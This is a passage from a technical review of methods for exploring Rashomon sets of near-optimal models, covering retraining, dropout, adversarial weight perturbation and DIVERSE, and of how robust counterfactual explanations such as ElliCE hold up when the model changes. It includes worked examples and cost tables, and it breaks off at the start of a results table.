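They do not spell out what the perturbations are meant to achieve. The wording suggests steps that raise the training loss itself, as in Wu and colleagues' method, and not steps that raise the score of a chosen class for a chosen input. If so, the three uses of AWP differ like this:

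| | What the steps raise | Where they stop | What happens to the changed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Loss on a batch of attacked images | When the change reaches a fraction of each layer's size | Training undoes the change |
| Hsu and Calmon | One class's score for one input | When the test loss passes the limit or the score passes 0.9 | They record its scores for that input |
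| Turbal and colleagues | Probably the loss on the training data | Just before the training loss passes the limit | It joins one ensemble that tests every explanation |

Because of this difference, advice that passes the ElliCE variant's test could easily fail a test with Hsu and Calmon's method. Suppose the bank tells applicant 4 that an extra $5,000 of income would lead to approval. In the ElliCE variant, the bank builds one ensemble and checks whether all its members approve the changed application. With Hsu and Calmon's method, it would start a new search that lowers the score of this application until it reaches the loss limit.

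An untargeted ensemble can still be a hard test. On the FICO credit dataset, 83% of T:Rex's counterfactuals survived retraining, but none survived the AWP ensemble. That result comes from one dataset and one rival method. On the German Credit data, 99% of T:Rex's counterfactuals survived the AWP ensemble, about as many as survived retraining. A paper that describes its explanations only as "robust to AWP" therefore omits an important detail, the search's objective.

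### How close AWP comes to the worst case

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* says that AWP "best explores the Rashomon set" of the methods it compares, but AWP can still miss the most extreme near-optimal model for an input. The same paper says that all its methods underestimate disagreement, and Hsu and Calmon say this of AWP too. We can see why in ridge regression, where the correct answer is known.

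Write $G$ for the matrix $X^\top X+\lambda I$. The prediction for an input $x$ is $x^\top w$, so its gradient with respect to the weights is just $x$. A search that follows this gradient moves from $w^*$ to $w^*+tx$ and adds $t^2\,x^\top Gx$ to the loss. It reaches the limit when this equals ε, and by then the prediction has moved by

$$x^\top x\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{x^\top G x}},\qquad\text{whereas the largest possible change is}\qquad \sqrt{\varepsilon\,x^\top G^{-1}x}.$$

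In the earlier example, $G$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and ε = 1. For the input (1, 1), the gradient search moves the prediction by 0.20, although a change of 0.51 is possible. The search changes both weights equally because both affect the prediction equally. But the loss is far more sensitive to the first weight, so changing that weight uses 96% of the margin. Changing the first weight by only 0.02 and the second by 0.49 gives the full change of 0.51.

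A search that raises the loss itself does worse still. At the exact minimum the gradient of the loss is zero, so such a search needs a small random nudge to get started. After that it moves fastest in the steepest direction, which here is the first weight, and leaves the set by the shortest route. The models with the most unusual predictions are often found in the flat directions, where the set extends furthest. The table compares the two searches on three inputs:

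| Input | Largest possible change in prediction | Search that raises the prediction | Search that raises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Neural networks are more complicated, and random training batches would make the loss-raising search less predictable than it is here. But Wu and colleagues' comparison with random shifts suggests that networks also have a few steep directions and many flat ones, so they are likely to have the same problem.

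A search can take this into account by moving in the direction $G^{-1}x$ instead of $x$, which divides out the steepness. Hsu and Calmon do something similar for logistic regression, using the Hessian to correct for steepness in updates that balance a pull towards the target score against a pull back towards low loss. The loss is convex, so a search that converges with these updates ends at the most extreme score possible for its level of loss. Hsu and Calmon note that the same updates could be applied to a neural network's last layer with the other layers fixed. Turbal and colleagues also correct for steepness in the last layer, but when generating counterfactuals, not in their AWP ensemble.

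Even a search in the right direction can stop too early. In the tiny network from earlier, whose output depends on the product $ab$, a straight line from the weights (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) leaves the Rashomon set and then re-enters it. AWP stops at the first crossing, so it misses the part of the set on the far side. It also starts from one trained network, and small steps are unlikely to take it into another basin. The bank could start searches from several retrained networks under one loss limit, but that multiplies the number of searches. A search could also continue along the boundary after reaching it, raising the score while holding the loss at the limit. Hsu and colleagues describe searching the boundary of a general Rashomon set as an open problem.

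With more than two classes, the search has a further limitation that better optimisation can't remove. It looks for the model with the highest score for each class, and these need not be the models that disagree most. Suppose there are three classes and the near-optimal models give the following scores:

| Models | Scores for the three classes | Rashomon Capacity of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | (0.51, 0.245, 0.245), (0.245, 0.51, 0.245), (0.245, 0.245, 0.51) | 1.07 |
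| Group 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 |

A perfect search would pick Group 1, because 0.51 is the highest score any class receives. The true Capacity is at least 1.50. One model per class is enough to determine the Capacity, but the right models may not be the ones that maximise each class's score. This problem does not arise with two classes, because the highest score for one class is the lowest for the other.

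### The 2022 comparison with retraining

Hsu and Calmon compared AWP with random retraining on four datasets. On the tabular datasets they retrained 100 networks for each random split of the data, and on CIFAR-10 they retrained 50. They then compared the Capacity of the inputs with the most disagreement, averaged over the top 1% and the top 5%, for ε of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. The two methods were tested under rather different conditions:

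| | UCI Adult | COMPAS | HSLS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data used for testing, retraining | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of data used for testing, AWP | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mean accuracy, retrained networks | 80.3% | 65.4% | 62.5% | 83.8% |
| Mean accuracy, AWP base networks | 80.3% | 64.6% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| Approximate AWP searches per split | 4,600 | 10,600 | 2,900 | 5,000 to 6,000 |

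AWP gave a higher Capacity than retraining, and Capacity rose with ε for both methods. Even at ε = 0.01, AWP found conflicting scores for a substantial share of the inputs.

Part of AWP's advantage may come from how Hsu and Calmon set the loss limits. For retraining, they add ε to the lowest loss among all the networks, but for AWP they add it to the loss of a single base network, which will usually be higher. If the bank's best retrained network has a loss of 0.493 and its base network has 0.500, then with ε = 0.01 the limits are 0.503 and 0.510. Models with losses between these limits would qualify for AWP but not for retraining. If Hsu and Calmon's code matched the printed algorithm, the overshoot at the end of each search would also favor AWP.

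The HSLS results are the hardest to interpret, because the AWP base networks were about eight percentage points more accurate than the retrained ones. The average for the retrained networks may include runs that the loss limit later excluded, but Hsu and Calmon don't explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 comparison rests on little data, since the top 1% of 500 or 600 images is only five or six, and its networks had trained for just three epochs.

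AWP's lead over retraining is still plausible, because each AWP search targets the input whose Capacity is being measured, while the retrained networks were not chosen to disagree on any particular input. The size of the lead is less certain. Measuring it properly would require running both methods with the same test cases, reference model and loss limit.

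## How much of the set each method reaches, and at what cost

An ensemble's coverage is how much of the full Rashomon set's range of predictions it reproduces. Nobody knows the full range for a neural network, so researchers can only compare ensembles with one another. For a linear model with two weights, they can compare an ensemble with the full range exactly.

### A case with a known answer

Suppose a bank fits its scores by least squares (ridge regression with λ = 0) on whitened data, so that $X^\top X=I$. The best weights are $w^*=(1,\,0.5)$, and the Rashomon set contains every model whose total squared error is within ε = 0.0625 of the minimum. This set, which is an ellipsoid for ridge regression, is here a disc around $w^*$ with radius $\sqrt{0.0625}=0.25$.

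An applicant with the inputs (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the bank approves anyone who scores above 0. The input vector has length 1, so moving the weights by 0.25 changes the score by at most 0.25. The applicant's score under near-optimal models therefore ranges from −0.05 to 0.45. The models that lead to a refusal lie in a thin slice at the edge of the disc, covering about 5% of its area.

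Random retraining never reaches that slice. The loss has a single minimum, so every run that trains to convergence ends at $w^*$, whatever its seed.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) finds the lowest-scoring model within the loss limit in one search. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input, so a search that lowers the score moves from $w^*$ in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) and reaches the loss limit at (0.85, 0.70). That model gives the applicant a score of 0.51 − 0.56 = −0.05. The opposite search ends at (1.15, 0.30) with a score of 0.45, so two searches recover the whole range. This works only because the data are whitened, which makes the loss equally steep in every direction.

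Gaussian dropout with α = 0.02 occasionally finds the slice. About 91% of its copies land inside the disc, but only about 0.6% of all copies both land there and refuse the loan. Another 1.9% refuse it from outside the disc, and Monte Carlo dropout would count those too. A sample of 100 copies has about a 53% chance of containing no near-optimal model that refuses the loan. More noise helps up to a point. At α = 0.06, the share of copies that land inside the disc and refuse the loan rises to about 1.6%, but 40% of copies miss the disc.

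| Ensemble | Scores for the applicant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full Rashomon set | −0.05 to 0.45 | 100% |
| Any number of converged retraining runs | 0.20 | 0% |
| 100 dropout copies, α = 0.02 (typical result) | about 0.00 to 0.40 | about 80% |
| Two AWP searches | −0.05 to 0.45 | 100% |

The table doesn't show one advantage of dropout. The same 100 copies also give varying scores for a second applicant, whereas AWP needs two more searches. This applicant has the inputs (0.8, 0.6) and scores 1.10, and near-optimal models can give scores from 0.85 to 1.35. The two existing AWP models both give exactly 1.10, because their searches moved the weights in a direction that doesn't affect this applicant's score.

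Two weights also flatter dropout, which reached only about a third of the largest possible shift in the earlier example with 100 weights.

### Small networks on tabular data

In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu and colleagues compared the three methods on six public datasets, three financial and three medical, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For each dataset they made 2,100 dropout copies of each kind and 600 to 900 retrained networks. They ran AWP only on the four smallest datasets, with loss margins from 0 to 0.040.

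AWP found the most disagreement. Both kinds of dropout mostly came next, and retraining came last. On the bank marketing and mammography data, retraining gave viable prediction ranges and ambiguity close to zero, while the dropout copies disagreed noticeably at the same loss.

On the credit approval data with ε = 0.004, only 16 of the 600 retraining runs met the loss limit. But at the same ε, about 222 bank marketing networks and 343 mammography networks met it, so a shortage of models cannot fully explain why retraining reaches so little of the set. The training schedule probably matters more. The reference networks trained for 100 epochs, but the retrained ones stopped after one to nine epochs on the bank data and after 11 to 19 on the mammography data. Networks that train so briefly have probably learned only the strongest patterns in the data, which are the same for every seed.

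The order of the methods is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. For measures that give one value per input, Hsu and colleagues plotted either the median or the 90th percentile in the main comparison, choosing whichever best showed the difference between dropout and the other methods. They describe dropout as comparable to AWP in the complete distributions for viable prediction range, score variance and Rashomon Capacity. The test sets on which AWP ranked first were also small, with 90 to 369 people.

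### Deep networks on images

With deep networks, the same researchers found the reverse of the previous result: retraining found more disagreement than dropout, although it had fewer candidates. This held for both networks they tested, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. For each network they made 250 dropout copies of each kind. They ran 120 retrainings for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet-50, again stopping at several different epochs.

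Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the many local minima of large networks, which retraining can reach and dropout cannot. The two methods performed alike on logistic regression, which has only one basin.

(In the disc example, retraining covers nothing and dropout covers 80%. The two examples don't conflict, because retraining a single-basin model gives varied weights only if the runs stop before they converge.)

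Hsu and colleagues tested only dropout on their largest task, detecting people in photographs with the network YoloV3, because retraining and AWP would have taken too long. The dropout models' average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's, but the models disagreed about the boxes drawn around people in 30% to 50% of the samples. We can't tell from this experiment how much more disagreement retraining would have found.

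### DIVERSE: searching with a handful of numbers

Eerlings and colleagues designed DIVERSE to keep the low cost of dropout but steer the search towards disagreement. It works as follows:

1. Train a reference network and freeze its weights.
2. Insert a small extra layer after the dense or convolutional layers, before their activation functions. Each extra layer multiplies every unit's signal by a number γ and adds a number β. This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM.
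3. Describe a candidate network by a short list of numbers $z$, between two and 64 of them. Fixed random matrices turn $z$ into a γ and a β for every unit in the network.
4. Propose a small group of lists, score each one, and shift the next proposals towards the lists that scored best. The algorithm that does this, CMA-ES, needs only the scores and no gradients.
5. Stop after about 80 candidates for each number in $z$, and keep the candidates whose loss on separate validation data is within ε of the reference network's.

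The formulas in step 3 are

$$\gamma=1+\tanh(zW_\gamma),\qquad \beta=\tanh(zW_\beta),$$

where $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ are the random matrices and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If $z$ is all zeros, every γ is 1 and every β is 0, which gives the reference network. Suppose instead that $z=(0.3,\,-0.1)$ and that the matrix columns for one unit are (0.4, −0.6) for γ and (−0.5, 0.2) for β. Then γ = 1 + tanh(0.18) ≈ 1.18 and β = tanh(−0.17) ≈ −0.17, so a signal of 2.00 becomes about 2.19. The same two numbers change every other unit as well, each by its own amount.

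This reduces the compute needed for the search but also narrows it. When $z$ has two entries, DIVERSE explores a two-dimensional surface in a space of millions of weights, and the random matrices determine which surface.

The score in step 4 is

$$F(z)=\text{Div}(z)\cdot\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta(z)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Div averages the share of decisions that differ from the reference network's and the typical distance between the two networks' probabilities. Δ is the relative increase in training loss. The exponential term lowers the score as the loss moves away from the reference loss.

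The penalty sharply reduces scores near the loss limit. In the first credit example, model A has a loss of 0.500, and models B and D have losses of 0.504 and 0.518. Suppose these were training losses and the score counted only changed decisions. Model B changes one decision in five and its loss is 0.8% higher than A's, so it keeps 92% of its score, or about 0.18. Model D changes two in five, but its loss is 3.6% higher, so it keeps only 20%, or about 0.08. With ε = 0.02 both models are in the Rashomon set, yet the search would move towards B, the less diverse one. The penalty also treats a lower loss like a higher one, so it reduces the scores of networks that improve on the reference. A search using this score will tend to stay inside the set and away from its edge, where the most extreme predictions occur.

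Eerlings and colleagues tested DIVERSE on handwritten digits (MNIST) with a three-layer network, chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) with ResNet-50, and CIFAR-10 images with VGG16. They compared it with retraining and Gaussian dropout for ε from 0.01 to 0.05, and gave each method the same number of candidate models. They left out AWP because they judged that it takes too much computation for large networks.

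Retraining gave the most disagreement on most measures. DIVERSE had a higher discrepancy than retraining on MNIST at the looser limits, and on the X-rays only at the loosest limit. DIVERSE scored higher than dropout on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, except on the viable prediction range, but lower on the X-rays at the stricter limits. Its viable prediction ranges were consistently low, as expected from a search that avoids the edge of the set.

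The comparison favours DIVERSE in the choice of settings. For each value of ε, the researchers reported the best of up to 300 DIVERSE configurations, which combined six lengths of $z$, ten starting points and five initial step sizes. They ran dropout with the settings its developers had published.

With 16 or more numbers in $z$, DIVERSE found no qualifying deep network for CIFAR-10 or the X-rays at any value of ε. Eerlings and colleagues attribute this to a harder search problem, but part of the reason may simply be that the first proposals are already far outside the Rashomon set. Each γ depends on a sum over all the numbers in $z$, so at the same step size the typical change to a signal grows with the square root of the length of $z$. The change is more than five times as large with 64 numbers as with two.

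### Why the order changes

Dropout does better than retraining on the six tabular datasets but worse on most of the image experiments. Network size is the best-supported explanation, because Hsu and colleagues saw the result reverse within a single study when they moved from one hidden layer to VGG16 and ResNet-50. In a deep network, different seeds lead to models that make different mistakes, and adding noise to one network cannot reach those models. But retraining also mostly did better on MNIST, where the network has only three layers, so the type of data and the length of training may matter as well as size.

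The loss limit also affects how the methods rank. You can reduce dropout noise until the copies meet the limit, but you can't steer a retraining run to a particular loss. Under a very strict limit, retraining therefore produces almost no qualifying networks and finds little ambiguity. Eerlings and colleagues used no limit below 0.01, which leaves more room for differences between seeds.

A third difference is the data used for selection. Eerlings and colleagues select models by validation loss and then measure disagreement on the test data, whereas the dropout method, as they point out, uses the test data for both. They consider their own rule stricter, but it is looser in one respect, because it doesn't limit the loss on the test data. Their X-ray network was 98% accurate on the validation data and 91% accurate on the test data, so another network could match it closely on the first, be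 clearly worse on the second, and still count as a member. Such networks would add disagreement to the retraining and DIVERSE ensembles, while dropout copies selected on the test data can't exceed the limit there. This could account for some of retraining's lead, although it can't explain the CIFAR results of Hsu and colleagues.

A fair comparison would use the same network, reference model, loss limit and data split for every method, and count the models in each ensemble. None of these studies does all of this for all three methods.

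### The cost of one model

Hsu and colleagues timed the methods on one computing platform. The table gives the average number of seconds per model:

| Dataset and network | Retraining | Gaussian dropout | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 19.35 | 0.0633 | not run |
| Bank marketing | 7.78 | 0.2200 | not run |
| Credit approval | 0.51 | 0.0019 | 10.18 |
| Dermatology | 0.11 | 0.0038 | 4.27 |
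| Mammography | 0.31 | 0.0024 | 10.09 |
| Contraception | 0.56 | 0.0071 | 21.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 485 | 4.10 | not run |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3,985 | 1.32 | not run |

On the tabular data, Gaussian dropout is 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and 1,122 to 5,345 times faster than AWP. AWP is about 20 to 39 times slower than retraining. On the image networks, dropout is 118 times faster than retraining for VGG16 and about 3,000 times faster for ResNet-50. Retraining the 80 ResNet-50 networks took more than three and a half days of computing in total.

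These ratios are rough. The dropout time for credit approval is 0.0019 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the measurement error is much larger than the time itself. The times exclude training the reference network, which dropout and AWP both need. The retrained networks stopped early, so retraining at full length would take longer than the times in the table.

Eerlings and colleagues report how long each method took to produce 640 candidate networks on one graphics card:

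| | MNIST | Chest X-rays | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 h 58 min | 8 h 16 min | 12 h 37 min |
| Gaussian dropout | 1 min 57 s | 5 min 47 s | 6 min 30 s |
| DIVERSE | 3 min 16 s | 7 min 15 s | 8 min 42 s |

On CIFAR-10, dropout is about 117 times faster than retraining here. The ratio is almost the same in the other study, although retraining a VGG16 took 71 seconds on this machine and 485 on the other. DIVERSE is 87 times faster than retraining, but its times cover one search and exclude the trials needed to pick the best of the 300 configurations.

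All these figures include candidates that fail the loss limit and so cannot be used. On the credit approval data with ε = 0.004, retraining took 0.51 seconds per run, but only about one run in 37 qualified, so each usable network took about 19 seconds. Each usable Gaussian copy took 0.0026 seconds, including the time spent on failures. At ε = 0.001, each usable retrained network took about 153 seconds.

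An AWP search that keeps the weights from just before the limit always produces a member of the set. At about 10 seconds per model, AWP is then cheaper than retraining on this dataset, although each of its runs takes 20 times as long. (The AWP time is an average that doesn't separate the loss limits, so this comparison is approximate.)

### The cost of one disagreement

The purpose of an ensemble is to find disagreement, so a model that agrees with the reference model on every input adds nothing, however little compute it takes to produce. Hsu and Calmon need at most one model per class to determine an input's Rashomon Capacity. The argument for AWP is that it searches directly for those models, which can be worth the compute, while random sampling may produce thousands of models that reveal no new disagreement.

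Suppose the bank wants to know whether any near-optimal network would approve one refused applicant. On the credit approval data, an AWP search takes as long as 20 retraining runs or about 5,300 dropout copies. If one retrained network in five approves the applicant, a few retraining runs will probably answer the question sooner. If only one in 100 does, AWP is about five times faster on average. AWP is faster than dropout only when fewer than one dropout copy in about 5,300 approves the applicant. With these timings, dropout would be much faster than AWP at the rate seen in the disc example, where about one copy in 160 was useful. Dropout is slower when the useful models are far from the reference model or when thousands of weights must change together, as is usual in a large network.

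Retrained networks and dropout copies can be reused for every person in a test set, but AWP needs a separate search for each person and class. The credit approval test set has 164 people and two classes, so AWP needs 328 searches. If the reported time is for one search, they would take about 56 minutes in total. All 600 retraining runs took about five minutes, and 2,100 Gaussian copies take about four seconds. For the 7,541 people in the Adult income test set, AWP would need 15,082 searches. These would take nearly two days at the same speed, and longer in practice because every step measures the loss on far more people.

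Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) takes more compute per model and per dataset than the other methods, but it can take less per disagreement found when someone checks predictions for only a few people and disagreement is rare.

Hsu and colleagues also calculate how the number of dropout copies must grow with the number of inputs, here applicants. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For one applicant, about 740 copies are enough to estimate the average score over all possible copies to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. For all 7,541 applicants at once, about 2,500 copies are enough, which is 3.4 times as many.

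That guarantee covers the average score of dropout copies around one network. Ambiguity and the viable prediction range depend on the highest and lowest scores in the Rashomon set, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A bank could estimate the average score accurately and still miss every model that would reverse a decision.

### Small ensembles that vary the data

How the models differ matters more than how many there are. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the EU's AI law requires information on how accurate a high-risk system is for specific people. They suggest that companies train many comparably accurate models and report how often these disagree about each person. Their method is a form of random retraining that varies the training data and model settings as well as the seed.

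The conflict ratio measures disagreement about one person as the share of the ensemble that gives the minority prediction. If 18 of 100 models refuse a loan and the rest approve it, the ratio is 0.18. The highest possible value is 0.5.

In one experiment, half of the generated points fell in a region where the two classes overlapped completely, so the correct conflict ratio was 0.5. An ensemble of 10,000 decision trees, all trained on the same 8,000 points, seriously underestimated this ratio. An ensemble of 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of 800 points, came close. Real employment data gave the same pattern. For neural networks on these data, ensembles trained on varied data also found more conflicting cases than ensembles that varied only the settings and the seed. The correct ratio for the networks is unknown, so this experiment shows an improvement but not how much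 disagreement was still missing.

Frohnapfel and colleagues compared their small ensembles of decision trees with the complete Rashomon set, which the program TreeFARMS can list for sparse trees. On COMPAS, an ensemble of 500 varied trees had an ambiguity of 48.0%, while the complete set of over two million trees had 52.0%. The ensemble therefore reached 92% of the complete set's ambiguity with about 0.025% of its trees.

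This result and Xin and colleagues' conclusion that sampling methods find only a tiny fraction of the Rashomon set can both be right. Xin and colleagues counted models, and most of the missing trees probably make much the same predictions as trees already found. The remaining gap still matters, because for four defendants in every 100, some near-optimal tree reverses the decision but none of the 500 trees does.

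It is uncertain how far the result extends to neural networks. First, this version of COMPAS has 12 yes-or-no features, so there are at most 4,096 kinds of defendant, and a few hundred varied trees can be enough to find most of the kinds on which near-optimal trees disagree. A neural network with thousands of weights and continuous inputs has far more ways to change one person's score without changing its average loss. Second, the limit for counting as near-optimal was loose. The best tree was 65.4% accurate, and a tree with a single question needed only about 59.4% to qualify.

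Small ensembles were less reliable for estimating the share of people with a high conflict ratio. The 500-tree approach overestimated it on COMPAS and a student dropout dataset, and tended to underestimate it on a European survey. Like disagreement and variance, a conflict ratio depends on how often each kind of model appears. TreeFARMS counts every tree once, while retraining favours the trees that training tends to produce. Frohnapfel and colleagues see this as a practical advantage of retraining, because a company would only deploy a tree that training tends to produce.

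### The three methods compared

| Method | Where it starts | What it covers | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random retraining | New random weights for every model | Many separate basins in deep networks, but few models near the loss limit. It found little disagreement in small tabular networks, and more when the training data also varied | A full training run per candidate: 0.1 to 19 seconds on tabular data, 1 to 8 minutes for VGG16, and for ResNet-50 under a minute on the chest X-rays but about 66 minutes on CIFAR-100. One ensemble serves all inputs | Training data and code. The weights of the deployed model are not needed, only its loss |
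| Rashomon dropout | One trained network | The neighbourhood of that network. It found more than retraining in small networks and less in deep ones | Under a quarter of a second per copy on tabular data and up to 4 seconds for the image networks. One ensemble serves all inputs | The network's weights, and labelled data to check the loss |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | One trained network, for each input and class | The most disagreement in small networks, one input at a time. It can miss other basins and the most extreme models | 4 to 21 seconds per search on small tabular datasets, with a new search for each class of each input | The network's weights and gradients, and labelled data to check the loss |

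## Testing whether explanations and predictions survive a change of model

Turbal and colleagues used each of the three methods to build an evaluator ensemble for testing advice given to people a model has rejected.

### The robustness score

A counterfactual explanation, such as the bank's advice to applicant 4 to earn an extra $5,000, usually gives the smallest change to the application that lifts its score to the cut-off. The changed application then scores almost exactly at the cut-off, so a slightly different model may reject it.

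The robustness score is the share of counterfactuals that work for every model in the evaluator ensemble. For $n$ counterfactuals $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an ensemble $\mathcal{R}^m(\varepsilon)$,

$$\text{Robustness}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,h(x_i)\text{ gives the desired decision for every }h\in\mathcal{R}^m(\varepsilon)\,\big].$$

Advice counts as robust only if it works for every model tested. Suppose the bank gives one piece of advice to each of five people and tests it on four models. Two pieces work for all four models, and the other three work for three models each. The advice passes 17 of the 20 checks, or 85%, but the robustness score is 40% because only two of the five pieces are robust.

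Adding models to an ensemble can therefore never raise the score. If each model independently has a 1% chance of refusing a changed application, ten models all approve it about 90% of the time, and 100 models all approve it about 37% of the time. Robustness scores are comparable only between ensembles of similar size.

Turbal and colleagues also measure the distance between the original and the changed application. They put continuous features on a common scale, so a distance of 1 could mean a change of one standard deviation in one feature. The distance matters because a method could reach a high robustness score by advising everyone to make extreme changes.

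### ElliCE's worst-case formula

ElliCE allows for a change of model while it is looking for the advice. For logistic regression, a model's score for an application $x$ is $\theta^\top x$, where θ holds the weights, and the bank approves if the score is at least a threshold $t$. Turbal and colleagues approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the best weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\varepsilon)=\{\,\theta : \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

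$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, at $\hat\theta$. The next step is to find the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to $x$. Write $\theta=\hat\theta+H^{-1/2}v$. The condition on θ becomes $\|v\|^2\le2\varepsilon$, so $v$ can lie anywhere in a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The score becomes $\hat\theta^\top x+v^\top H^{-1/2}x$. It is lowest when $v$ points directly away from $H^{-1/2}x$ and reaches the surface of the ball, which gives

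$$\min_{\theta\in\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\varepsilon)}\theta^\top x=\hat\theta^\top x-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

The model with this lowest score lies in the direction $-H^{-1}x$ from $\hat\theta$, a steepness-corrected direction that a plain gradient search in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) misses. ElliCE then looks for the application closest to the original one whose worst-case score is at least $t$. It finds each worst-case score with one calculation instead of checking infinitely many models.

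For example, suppose a lender scores people on income alone, in standard deviations from the average. The best model's score equals the income, the threshold is 0, and $H$ has 0.2 in both diagonal entries (one for the income weight, one for the constant term) and zeros elsewhere. The worst-case score for income $x$ is then $x-\sqrt{10\varepsilon(x^2+1)}$. The table shows the advice for someone half a standard deviation below the average:

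| ε | Income needed | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | none is enough | – |

At ε = 0.10, the ellipsoid includes a model that ignores income completely. For every income, some model in the ellipsoid predicts refusal, so no advice can be robust to the whole set.

Turbal and colleagues prove that the change required for a robust counterfactual grows with ε, except in trivial cases. For linear models, they also prove that the closest robust counterfactual is unique, and that a small change in someone's application moves this counterfactual by no more than the same amount.

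The robustness penalty is the square-root term in the formula. A further theorem shows that, among applications of a given length (distance from the average applicant, if all features are standardised), the penalty is smallest for those that point along the direction in which $H$ is largest. Turbal and colleagues conclude that ElliCE steers advice towards important features. This doesn't quite follow, because the theorem describes where the changed application lies, not which features changed. A large $H$ in some direction also means that near-optimal models have similar weights there, but those weights could all be close to zero, in which case the feature hardly matters.

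ElliCE can either search freely through the space of possible applications or calculate the worst-case score of every case in the training data, discard those below the threshold, and recommend the nearest one left. Recommendations from the second search are realistic in the sense that each is a real case.

ElliCE also lets users hold constant any features that people cannot change, such as age. In an example from the German Credit data, a 44-year-old man had applied to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months. The closest robust counterfactual changed the loan to 7,584 marks over 37 months and his age to 54. With his age and several other features held constant, ElliCE suggested a loan of 7,073 marks over about 35 months and a registered telephone.

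### What the guarantee leaves out for a network

A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped as a function of all its weights, so ElliCE freezes every layer except the last, uses the frozen layers' output $h(x)$ in place of $x$, and applies the formula to the last layer's weights. One network in the experiments, with 18 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, had 1,697 weights and biases. The ellipsoid covers only the 33 in the last layer, while retraining changes all 1,697.

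The guarantee also covers only the ellipsoid, not the true Rashomon set, even for the weights that ElliCE does vary. For example, if a model gives every applicant the same log-odds of repaying and 90% repay, the best log-odds is 2.20. With ε = 0.05, the ellipsoid runs from 1.14 to 3.25 and the true set from 1.27 to 3.43, so the ellipsoid includes some models that are not near-optimal and misses others that are. For an approved applicant, the error here is on the cautious side because the ellipsoid extends too low, but the formula doesn't guarantee that in general.

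For networks, ElliCE starts from the original application and takes gradient steps that balance several aims, including a short distance from that application and a high worst-case score, until the worst-case score reaches the threshold. The advice works for every model in the ellipsoid, but it may not be the closest advice that does, and the theorems about uniqueness and stability no longer apply to the application itself. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that for networks their analysis captures "local rather than global model multiplicity".

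### The rival methods

Turbal and colleagues compared ElliCE with four other methods that try to make counterfactuals robust:

- T:Rex scores each candidate for stability, using a measure that depends on variance, and accepts it if the measure passes a threshold. It gives a probabilistic guarantee against the changes that ordinarily occur between models.
- ROAR adds the worst effect of a limited change in the model's parameters to the loss that it minimises when searching for a counterfactual.
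- Interval abstractions let every weight and bias vary by up to an amount δ and use mixed integer programming to check that the decision holds throughout.
- PROPLACE also uses interval bounds, but it restricts counterfactuals to mixtures of realistic cases.

The last two methods limit the change in the weights rather than the rise in loss, so their results for a network can depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights it has. For example, a network that outputs $a\cdot\max(0,bx)-0.5$ and approves when the output is positive computes exactly the same function with $a=0.5$, $b=2$ as with $a=0.005$, $b=200$. With δ = 0.01, the allowed changes hardly affect the first version, but they can set $a$ to zero in the second. The network then refuses everyone, so no counterfactual passes.

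Turbal and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Rescaling the layers can produce an equivalent network for which no single δ is both small enough to exclude such degenerate models and large enough to matter in every layer. ElliCE limits the loss instead, so rescaling doesn't change its ellipsoid, except through the small term it adds to make $H$ invertible. The effect of scale on δ may also be why the interval methods needed very different settings for different models. The search range for δ in interval abstractions was 0.2 to 3.0 for linear models and 0.002 to 0.1 for networks.

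### The experiments

The experiments used nine public tabular datasets on lending, health, reoffending, banknotes, wine and irises, with between 530 and 9,470 cases after balancing the two classes. For each dataset, Turbal and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with four-fold cross-validation, holding out each quarter of the data in turn for testing. In each round they trained a base model, generated counterfactuals for it with every method, and tested them on the three evaluator ensembles described earlier. All counterfactuals change a prediction from class 0 to class 1, whatever the classes mean. In the usual coding of the Diabetes data, class 1 means having the disease, so these results are useful for testing the methods but not as advice.

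They tried a range of loss limits and tabulated results for an ε of 10% of the base model's training objective. For a base model with an objective of 0.500, the limit would be 0.550, looser than the 0.520 in the credit example. The table gives some of the robustness scores for neural networks, with the average distance in brackets:

| Dataset and method | Retraining | Dropout | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
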